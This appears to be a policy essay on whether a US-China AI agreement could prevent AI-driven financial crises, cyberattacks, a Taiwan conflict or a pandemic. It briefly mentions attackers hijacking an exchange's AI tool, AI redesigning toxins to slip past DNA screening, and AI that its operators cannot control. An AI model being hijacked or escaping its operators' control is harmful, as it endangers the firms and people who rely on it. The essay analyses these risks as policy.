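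Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest will be false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Each fix changes a working system, and a rushed fix can cause an outage. The Bank of England expects more of these errors even if attackers never gain an advantage over defenders.

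The Bank set out three scenarios, without giving probabilities. In the best case, defenders keep the backlog of unfixed flaws stable but are under constant strain. In an intermediate case, large banks protect themselves but a smaller supplier that many of them share does not, or an attack on electricity or telecoms spreads to finance. In the worst case, the backlog grows quickly and attackers use the same flaw against several firms and suppliers at once, which disrupts payments, trading and settlement. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), also puts more weight on shared infrastructure and common providers than on new kinds of attack.

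European officials are at least as worried. The European Central Bank (ECB) fears that AI is making cyberattacks cheaper while protection becomes more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Its president, Christine Lagarde, calls AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

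### What attackers have done so far

Events in late 2026 partly tested these fears. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, as TechTarget reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The damage came mainly from precautions and hurried repairs, much as the Bank of England had expected.

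Later that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. That was roughly four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new step and that the others needed no AI. The theft is good evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to valuable systems, but weak evidence that a frontier model made the attackers much more capable.

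Encryption protects nearly all electronic payments, so a general method of breaking it could affect every bank at once. In September, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to help factor an 896-bit number from a public challenge that measures the strength of RSA, a widely used form of encryption. According to PostQuantum.com, Weis thinks many organisations with large data centres could now break 1024-bit keys. Banks generally use keys of at least 2048 bits, which are far harder to break, but their older equipment may use shorter ones.

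On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the encryption that is meant to replace RSA. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack does not break the new American standards, though it expects the attack to improve. The attack would also need a far more powerful quantum computer than anyone has demonstrated. Unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use may matter sooner. Because of them, US officials urged faster replacement of that encryption the same week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Nobody has publicly linked a theft or an outage to any of these findings.

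None of these events was a systemic crisis. The IMF had concluded in 2024 that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic" (quoted in World Economic Forum, *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns*, 2024). In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published about a month after the PHP emergency, the Bank of England still described the British financial system as resilient. It also judged that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly since July, partly because open-weight models and AI agents had improved.

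The lack of a US-China agreement matters here mainly because of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. The Bank of England cites evidence that these models may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. If Washington and Beijing both stopped their companies from publishing models with strong hacking abilities, banks would have more time to fix the flaws that closed models are finding now. The voluntary American reviews are a small step in this direction.

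Such a limit would have done nothing about the PHP flaws, which defenders found with American commercial models, and a stricter limit might have left them for someone else to find. North Korea would not be a party to the agreement either. But the United States and China do have a shared interest in protecting each other's banks. In November 2023, criminals attacked the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its trades in US government debt. The parent bank had to send money to cover what the unit owed. A working incident channel might stop one government from wrongly blaming the other for an attack like that.

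### Trading and lending systems that react alike

On May 6, 2010, American share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. US market regulators traced the "flash crash" to how simple trading programs responded to one another. An investment fund had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts that track a share index. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price.

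High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. The extra trading looked like healthy demand, so the fund's program sold faster. A five-second halt in the futures market broke the cycle. No major bank failed, and regulators later introduced limits on how far a share's price can move before trading pauses.

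AI could make such a cycle harder to stop if many firms use models that reason alike. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, a study of AI in the financial system, the Bank of England warns that firms with more advanced AI strategies could take increasingly similar positions and then act alike under stress. Their models might come from the same few companies or be trained on the same data. Each firm could consider its own strategy safe without knowing how many others had adopted it.

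Borrowing makes this much more dangerous. Suppose a fund borrows $80 to buy $100 of shares, and its lender requires it to cover at least 20 per cent of its holdings with its own money. If the shares fall by 5 per cent, the fund has $95 of shares and $15 of its own money. To get back to 20 per cent, it must cut its holdings to $75, which means selling about a fifth of its shares. If a hundred such funds hold the same shares, their sales push the price down further and force another round of selling.

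AI does not yet run much of the market in this way. Trading firms mostly use the more autonomous systems for research, writing software and surveillance, according to the Bank of England. The Bank is concerned about what happens if those systems start to beat older models in tests and firms let them trade. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), it judged that risks from AI in finance were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". It is now using simulations to test whether AI trading agents herd, or copy one another's trades, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one project with the Bank for International Settlements, language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market.

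Not all early experiments support the fear of herding. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested language models in a classic laboratory experiment in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. People often ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, but the models mostly relied on theirs, which should make bubbles less likely. When told to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more in situations where it made sense to do so.

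Other studies are less reassuring. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated market in which models stuck closely to the strategies they were given, and warns that similar models could respond alike to the same prompts. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that simpler learning programs learned to compete less and earn higher profits together, although they could not communicate. These were all artificial markets, and real trading firms would have risk managers who could switch a program off. The experiments suggest that the models' instructions and goals may matter as much as how similar the models are.

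Lending could go wrong more slowly. If many banks used one model to judge borrowers and it underestimated a risk, they would all lend too much to the same people and then cut back together. The IMF raised a different problem in an April 2026 note on AI agents that make payments. AI models can give different answers to the same request, but a payment system has to produce a definite result every time.

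Supervisors may not notice such problems early. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, found in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI in finance, partly because they lacked comparable data. It issued draft guidance on responsible use in June 2026.

Sullivan includes a crash caused by AI trading among the dangers that the US and China should discuss. Sharing information could help, but either country can act without an agreement. Each regulates its own exchanges, and both already belong to the Financial Stability Board. Chinese exchanges tightened their rules for high-frequency trading in July 2025 without waiting for a US commitment. A cap on frontier models would also do little to prevent such a crash, since programs far simpler than today's AI caused the crash of 2010.

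### Would the investment pay for itself?

AI companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips before they know how much customers will pay for the results. Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. At the top of that range, a 10 per cent return would require $900 billion of annual profit after energy costs and depreciation (the value equipment loses as it ages). Ferguson concludes that the companies would need $2.7 trillion of annual revenue, equal to nearly a tenth of the American economy.

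Ferguson does not explain how he gets from $900 billion to $2.7 trillion, but assuming that everything the companies bought wore out in five years gives exactly that figure. Depreciation would be $1.8 trillion a year, and adding the $900 billion of profit makes $2.7 trillion. That leaves nothing for electricity or staff, so on this assumption his estimate is too low. If the average asset lasted ten years, the total before electricity and staff would fall to $1.8 trillion. Buildings last longer than five years. The evidence on chips is mixed, because new designs make old ones obsolete but shortages have kept older chips in use.

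Total spending matters even more. With $4 trillion of spending and equipment that lasts five years, the companies would need about $1.2 trillion a year before paying for energy and staff. According to the Bank of England, market forecasts collected by Bloomberg put spending by five large technology companies at just over $1 trillion in 2028. Ferguson's higher figure implies an average of $1.8 trillion a year. But the same forecasts were below $600 billion six months earlier, so his figure may not stay far-fetched.

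Revenue is far below all of these amounts. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and nearly 20 per cent below its internal expectations, according to National Business Daily's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). OpenAI is only one seller, and companies such as Alphabet also profit when AI improves their advertising or other products. Ferguson's arithmetic shows how quickly revenue has to grow but doesn't rule out that growth.

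### The share falls of late 2026

Investors began to doubt the AI boom in the autumn. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web). An index of chipmakers briefly fell more than 10 per cent that day (Reuters, *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade*, 2026). By November 20, the Nasdaq had dropped to 23,085 and lost all its gains for the year (The Bull, *Nasdaq Composite Moves Red On Year, As Tech Sells Down*, 2026). A narrower index of 100 large Nasdaq companies lost another 4 per cent on November 25 (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026).

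Prices then recovered somewhat before falling again. The chip index passed 10,000 on December 3 and lost 6.4 per cent the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The National Business Daily attributes the drop mainly to news of OpenAI's missed target. But Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had also delayed a financial filing after finding serious weaknesses in its internal controls, and its shares fell almost 8 per cent. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, above its November low. Anthropic's shares rose to a record that day, so investors had not turned against every AI company.

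These falls hurt shareholders without causing a financial crisis. The Bank of England wrote in late November that spillovers between markets had been limited. In July, it had tested a much worse scenario, in which American shares fell by 45 per cent over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rose sharply. British output fell by 2.2 per cent in that scenario, mostly because credit became more expensive, and British banks survived. The damage in the United States would presumably be greater, because households there own more of these shares and AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500 by value.

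The results depend on who has lent the money. At the end of 2025, the five largest AI spenders owed only 3 per cent of the outstanding debt of financially strong American companies, but they are now borrowing much faster. The Bank of England expects their bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and disclose less, provided an estimated 34 per cent of the financing for AI investment in 2025, up from 9 per cent a year earlier.

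Some of the investment is also circular. A technology company may invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on the company's products, so both report growth and it is hard to tell how much demand comes from real customers. In a downturn, the developer's financial trouble would quickly hurt its investor. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that euro-area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices but could be hurt through their links with funds and other non-banks. In November, policymakers at the ECB and the Federal Reserve raised concerns about an AI bubble, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

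A collapse at the end of 2026 would look more like 2000 than 2008, because shareholders would still take most of the losses. That could change if borrowing continues at this pace for a few more years. Governments are also heavily in debt and central banks are raising interest rates to control inflation, so both would find it harder to support the economy than they did in 2020.

### Could a pause bring down AI shares?

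The lack of limits on AI is only indirectly connected to this danger. Fear of China helps companies win political support for building quickly, but they would spend heavily anyway to beat one another. Limits agreed several years ago might have kept the boom smaller. An agreement signed now could cause the fall in share prices it was meant to prevent, because investors have valued these companies on the assumption that they will keep building larger data centres and selling better models.

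Investors already respond to the prospect of restrictions. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists the possibility that Democrats would slow data-centre construction among the worries behind the November 5 fall. A treaty capping the computing power used for training would be a much bigger shock to chip companies. One that only required tests before release would probably cost them little, since developers would still need chips.

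A small piece of contrary evidence is that Anthropic's shares rose on seven consecutive trading days up to December 4, including the day Amodei disclosed the company's recent pause. But Anthropic can still sell its existing models. Investors may also have thought that caution would help it win customers, an advantage that would disappear if every company had to pause.

The risk that share prices would fall is a reason to design an agreement carefully, perhaps by announcing it well in advance and phasing it in, but it is not a strong reason to refuse one that would make a pandemic much less likely. If the investments can't pay for themselves, delaying an agreement would also let the debt grow.

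### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs. Ferguson fears that China may strike first to prevent an American cyberattack, and he considers control of TSMC the most obvious aim of such a strike. Control of TSMC would give China the chips it lacks and deny them to the United States. He also thinks the risk of an American cyberattack grows the longer Xi waits.

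Ferguson cites Eyck Freymann's suggestion that China, instead of invading Taiwan, could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering the island. The United States would then have to decide whether to use force against what looked like an administrative measure. Ferguson thinks American deterrence has been weaker since the war with Iran. The war used up many precision weapons, and by its end the US navy still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force without unacceptable losses.

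A conflict over Taiwan could do more economic damage than anything else considered here. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, in its first year, and that a blockade without a war would cost about 5 per cent. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), the research company Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or military response. These estimates depend heavily on how long the crisis lasts and who joins it, but even Bloomberg's lower figure would mean a global recession.

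The weak part of the argument is China's motive. Controlling Taiwan would not remove the AI models and chips that the United States already has, so it would not prevent the cyberattack that Xi supposedly fears, and it would give Washington a much stronger reason to launch one. Losing the supply of new chips would slow American companies only over months and years, as they ran out of stock and could not replace older machines.

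China might also gain little from the factories. They depend on foreign engineers, chemicals and software, and on machines from the Dutch company ASML that need regular servicing. Ferguson replies that threats to destroy the factories or stop servicing the machines "ring hollow", because the United States needs the chips too. That is true while the chips are still reaching American customers, but if China cut off the supply, Washington would have much less reason to keep the factories running.

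Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would reduce Chinese output by almost 17 per cent in the first year, compared with less than 7 per cent for the United States. A Chinese leader might accept that loss for the sake of unification, but it is a lot to lose for an uncertain gain in computing power. A customs dispute would cost China less, at least at first, which makes it the more believable version of Ferguson's scenario.

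Ferguson concedes that most experts think a crisis is further away than he does. His June paper emphasised that the United States would have Mythos, and China would not, for at least six months. Those six months have passed without a Chinese move against Taiwan, and in November the two presidents agreed to work on "strategic stability". American companies have since produced stronger models, so Ferguson could answer that these have prolonged the period of danger. But if every new American model prolongs it, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his prediction.

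An AI agreement might help if fear of an American lead is pushing Xi towards Taiwan. To reassure him, it would have to restrain how the United States uses the hacking abilities it already has, or loosen the chip controls that make TSMC so valuable to Beijing. A cap on future models would do neither. China's claim to Taiwan also long predates AI, and an AI agreement would not end it.

### How the routes compare

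The dangers could also occur together. A blockade of Taiwan would probably also bring down AI shares, because AI companies' growth forecasts depend on the chips it would cut off. A cyberattack would do more harm during a market panic, when banks already distrusted one another. The Bank of England is particularly concerned about several weaknesses causing harm at the same time.

The table ranks the four routes by the damage each could do in a severe but believable case. The second and third are close, since an attack that corrupted banks' records could be worse than a collapse in AI shares.

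| Route | Severity | Evidence that AI could cause it | Dependence on the missing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan crisis | 1st: up to about a tenth of world output in a year | 4th: China's motive is mostly Ferguson's inference | 2nd: some, if fear of the American lead is driving China |
| Collapse of AI investment | 2nd: a recession, and worse if debt spreads the losses | 1st: shares have fallen and borrowing is growing fast | 3rd: little, and an agreement could itself start the fall |
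| Attack on finance or shared software | 3rd: days or weeks without normal payments | 2nd: models find serious flaws, but no attack has been systemic | 1st: joint limits on open-weight models could give defenders more time |
| Trading and lending systems that react alike | 4th: probably a brief crash, unless heavily indebted funds fail | 3rd: a precedent from 2010, but few firms let AI trade alone | 4th: almost none, since each country regulates its own markets |

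## Would a US-China agreement prevent these events?

No agreement now under discussion would cover every route to catastrophe, and most would make an event less likely without preventing it. An agreement's effect depends largely on whether its terms cover something the attack or collapse relies on. Someone trying to start a pandemic needs a pathogen, and perhaps made-to-order DNA, as well as a helpful AI model. An attack on payment systems relies on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, while AI shares can collapse simply because investors change their minds.

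Proposals range from a telephone line to a halt in AI development. The table lists seven, roughly in order of how much each government would have to give up.

| Term | Biological route it would reach | Economic route it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Little, unless they covered suspected misuse | A cyberattack or accident that one country might blame on the other | Anything nobody has noticed yet |
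| Shared testing methods | Release of a model whose developer doesn't know it is dangerous | The same, for hacking abilities | A developer who knows and releases it anyway |
| Common rules for releasing open-weight models | Non-state actors using future models | Criminals using future models against banks | Models already published, and developers elsewhere |
| Joint standards for screening DNA orders | An attacker who has to buy DNA, whatever model gave the advice | None | State laboratories, natural or stolen pathogens, suppliers elsewhere |
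| A ban on attacking financial infrastructure | None | A state attack on payments, and perhaps China's fear of one | Criminals, other states and market crashes |
| A non-proliferation regime for the most capable models | Non-state actors and most other states | The same, for cyberattacks | The two powers' own weapons programmes and accidents |
| A pause | Dangers from models more capable than today's | The same, for cyberattacks | Today's models, and a fall in AI shares that the pause might itself start |

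Less strict terms can sometimes stop attacks that stricter ones would not. Screening DNA orders would cost either country fairly little, yet it could stop an attacker who had already downloaded a dangerous model, which a pause in AI development could not do.

### From alerts to a pause

The two governments have already agreed to the weakest term, an incident channel, which they announced in September. Before that month's talks, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, had called for much the same thing, an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. Hotlines between the two countries have a mixed history, as the think tank admits. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

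Most companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. These checks were voluntary when *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) pointed out that a malicious customer could go to a company that skipped them. Even if nine suppliers in ten screened their orders, a customer who knew which ones didn't could avoid the checks every time. A strict rule in one country would push malicious customers to suppliers abroad, so screening is a better subject for an agreement than most.

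Many of the large DNA suppliers are in the United States or China, so a common standard would close much of the gap in screening. Trager wants a mandatory global system. Any standard would also need regular updates, because Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them until its developers improved it. Screening also can't stop someone who gets a pathogen from an animal, a patient or a laboratory freezer.

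A ban on attacking financial systems has a partial precedent. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary rule that states should not deliberately damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. American agencies have since accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in power, water and communications networks in order to disrupt them in a war. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the May summit, urged Washington to restate its red lines against attacks on civilian infrastructure and to promise the same restraint.

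Such a promise might slightly ease fear of an American cyberattack, a fear that Ferguson thinks could push Xi to act against Taiwan. It would do little to protect banks, because neither government gains much in peacetime by wrecking a financial system that its own companies use, and the people who rob banks and exchanges would not be parties to the agreement.

Ferguson himself proposes a regime to stop the most dangerous models from spreading. He has since become more alarmed, and in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) he predicts that AI will bring the next pandemic and the next global financial crisis. The obvious model for his regime is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and gave them a reason to stop others from building any. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons. Nine have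 them today, and Trager gives the treaty and the policies around it much of the credit for keeping the number that low. He also thinks that powerful states seldom accept limits on their own power, so an agreement among them to restrict everyone else is easier to set up than a ban that applies to all.

The comparison with nuclear weapons makes an AI agreement look more effective than it would be, for two reasons. First, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes the nuclear order as remarkably successful, but counts American protection for allies, export controls and intelligence as parts of it, along with the treaties. Protected countries had less need of a bomb, but a promise of protection would not dissuade a terrorist who wants a model. Second, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, whereas a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy.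 Even a perfect regime would leave the most capable models with the two superpowers, so it would not prevent an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap the computing that anyone may use to train a model and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People could keep using current AI that the coalition considered safe. The agreement might stop the danger from growing, but it would not remove models that can already find flaws in banks' software.

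### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 convention shows what a ban can achieve without a system for checking compliance. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. They have since agreed that this also rules out using them, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited in war. The convention defines the weapons by purpose, covering any germ or toxin held in a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification. Vaccine research can therefore continue, but a virus designed with AI as a weapon would be illegal, even though the treaty wasn't written with AI in mind.

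The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from making biological weapons by any method. The popular proposal to outlaw using AI to make them would therefore add little unless it also specified what developers must do with their models. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the Council in September to start small, for example with such a ban.

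The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent body to inspect them (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). This is partly because the great powers didn't much want biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, confident that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. According to Trager, governments thought monitoring was less important for biological weapons because they had better weapons, and they later included monitoring in the chemical weapons treaty because they considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield. The Soviet Union also opposed foreign inspectors.

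A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. Soon after signing it, the government set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which became the core of the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and other governments learned the scale of the programme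 only when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Former Soviet scientists have said that they and their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too. A ban that nobody can check may not calm the suspicions that lead governments to want a biological weapon, which could cause a pandemic. *Trump-Xi Summit*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, applies the same logic to AI. If the United States tries to lock China out of a technology that American experts call a threat to humanity, Chinese leaders may become more suspicious of American intentions in general, including on biological weapons. There is no sign yet that they have. If the theory is right, even an AI agreement that left out biology could make a biological weapons programme less likely by reducing mistrust.

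The convention still made biological weapons shameful, so a government that wants them has to hide the work, and its scientists cannot publish it or boast about it. In 2022 Trager could name only one state, Syria, that had recently claimed to have such weapons. He infers that the ban has greatly reduced their effect on world affairs despite the Soviet violation, although he concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without the ban. States must also have held back partly because an army can't control where a contagious disease spreads. The State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea, both members of the convention, have offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

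An AI agreement without checks might therefore deter governments that were only mildly tempted and fail against a determined one. It would also have less stigma behind it than a ban on biological weapons, since companies announce new frontier models at press events and investors reward them for it. But a narrower act, such as publishing a model that its developer knows can help someone make a pathogen, might come to carry some of the stigma of biological weapons.

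### The talks in Geneva

Members of the convention have spent the past four years trying to repair it. Their 2022 conference set up a working group and put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. That year, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

Progress has been slow. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. A session in February made only modest progress, he wrote in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of August, 93.5 per cent of the draft was green, the colour for agreed text, or yellow (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*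 (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) lists the group's tenth session, the last before its mandate ends, for December 7 to 11. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but said it still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow new science.

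The draft that delegates are trying to agree on this week would create one body to review scientific developments and another to help members cooperate on peaceful biology, but it would not provide the missing inspectors. On verification, delegates have been negotiating a list of subjects for further discussion. Even if they agree this week, a review conference would have to approve all of this in 2027.

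One of the hardest disputes under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is over transfers. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse. A non-proliferation regime for AI would face the same dispute, because countries denied the best models would ask what they were getting in return.

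Trump suggested a quicker fix in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Shaw and colleagues think AI could help analysts notice changes in satellite images and combine them with purchasing patterns, orders for biological materials and signs of activity in remotely run laboratories. But someone has to supply most of that data, and a government that won't admit inspectors has little reason to hand over its laboratories' purchase records. Other countries would also have to trust whoever built the system, which may be hard if the system is American. The idea could make inspections cheaper and better targeted, but states would still have to agree to them.

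### People and countries that sign nothing

An arms control agreement between the US and China would bind two governments that have strong reasons to avoid a pandemic. It would not bind criminals who attack banks, or groups like the Aum Shinrikyo cult that might want to cause a pandemic.

Supporters reply that everyone else depends on the two powers. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, and most of the best chips are American designs. In June, Ferguson wrote that Europe really had only one AI company, France's Mistral, whose most advanced model ranked 114th on one leaderboard. Treaties have also long restricted non-state actors through governments. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state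 actors to get them. An AI agreement could likewise require each government to regulate its own developers.

The reply is convincing about who can build a frontier model but much less convincing about who can use one. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, recommends three protections against the spread of dangerous AI. Compute security keeps advanced chips from smugglers, information security keeps model weights from thieves, and AI security uses safeguards to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A terrorist who wanted to use a well-protected closed model would have to get past at least one of these protections.

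Publishing a model's weights removes most of this protection. A group needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model but only a few servers to run a finished one, and it can rent those. Cloud companies could check their customers more carefully, but smaller versions of these models will run on equipment that people own.

How much an agreement could do therefore depends on timing. According to Ferguson, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it expected open-weight developers, foreign programmes and others to match the model within six to 18 months, a period that began in October 2026 and will end in October 2027. By comparison, the working group in Geneva has taken four years to draft a set of recommendations.

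If the two powers did stop publishing models with dangerous abilities, the delay would last until the best developer in a third country caught up. If that took a year, vaccine makers and banks would have about a year to prepare. The Center for American Progress and others also write about gaining time this way, though for research into controlling AI. The delay may also shrink. An article in Persuasion predicts that better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years, let small groups build even superintelligence without anyone being able to monitor them. Its timetable is speculative, but the cost of matching any given level of ability has been falling for years.

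Washington and Beijing would also find this limit hard to accept. Open-weight models are central to China's AI strategy, and Xi praised openness in July when he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's new international AI body. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so a rule against open release would restrict China far more. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own. Beijing could complain that this rule similarly favors the United States.

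Xi also said in July that AI should be secure and controllable, which some experts took as a hint that China might restrict open-weight models if they caused security problems. According to the Center for American Progress, the US administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary reviews after American technology companies objected to action against the models. The administration has been stricter with American companies, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for several weeks. So far it has held back only closed American models, which are easier to control than open-weight ones.

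### Narrower proposals

Some specialists would rather start from dangers both governments already accept. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It proposes common rules for models trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, a size that South Korean and Chinese documents already use as a marker. Developers would test these models before release and report serious incidents, such as the failure of a biological safeguard, within about 72 hours.

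Such reports would extend the incident channel to pandemics, which improves on what the governments announced. A report within seventy-two hours might be soon enough for a failed safeguard, but it would be far too slow for an attack on payments. The size threshold could also miss some capable models, because distillation can pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. And the list leaves out most of the economic dangers. Both governments worry about hackers, but none of the four items on the list covers excessive investment or trading programs that all react the same way.

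In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, as it was for the ozone layer. Lewis thinks the parties must also agree that they need to act on the threat, and he judges that China believes it can manage the risks of AI without slowing down. Since his article appeared in August, both governments have described the dangers but neither has accepted a limit, which supports his view. The ozone example also favours Greminger's argument because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that the treaty banned.

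Biology may still be the best place to begin. In late August, China's state broadcaster published conditions for talks with the United States. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to start by defining that difference. They would struggle to do so for hacking, because intelligence agencies in both countries use the same abilities. Neither government has a comparable use for a chatbot that tells strangers how to make a virus more contagious, and companies in both countries would lose few customers by blocking the answer. Legitimate virology would be the hard part, because the same answer can help to make a vaccine.

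China Books Review proposes extending the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to "AI-accelerated threats to biosecurity". The nuclear principle works because a launch is a single decision that a government can reserve for a human. Biosecurity has no equivalent decision, and a terrorist who follows a model's advice already meets the requirement for human control. The principle would make more sense as a rule that no AI system may order dangerous DNA or run experiments on dangerous pathogens unless a qualified person approves each step. That rule could prevent some accidents as laboratories automate and would require little sacrifice from either country, but it would not hinder a terrorist who uses AI for advice, which is the threat most people have in mind.

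Shaw and colleagues focus on AI companies instead, because a company's decision about whether and how to release a model can change the danger before any government has drafted a rule. In April 2026 they brought more than 100 experts from companies, governments and universities to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later issued seven principles, including that developers must help manage risks in advance. Several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the process.

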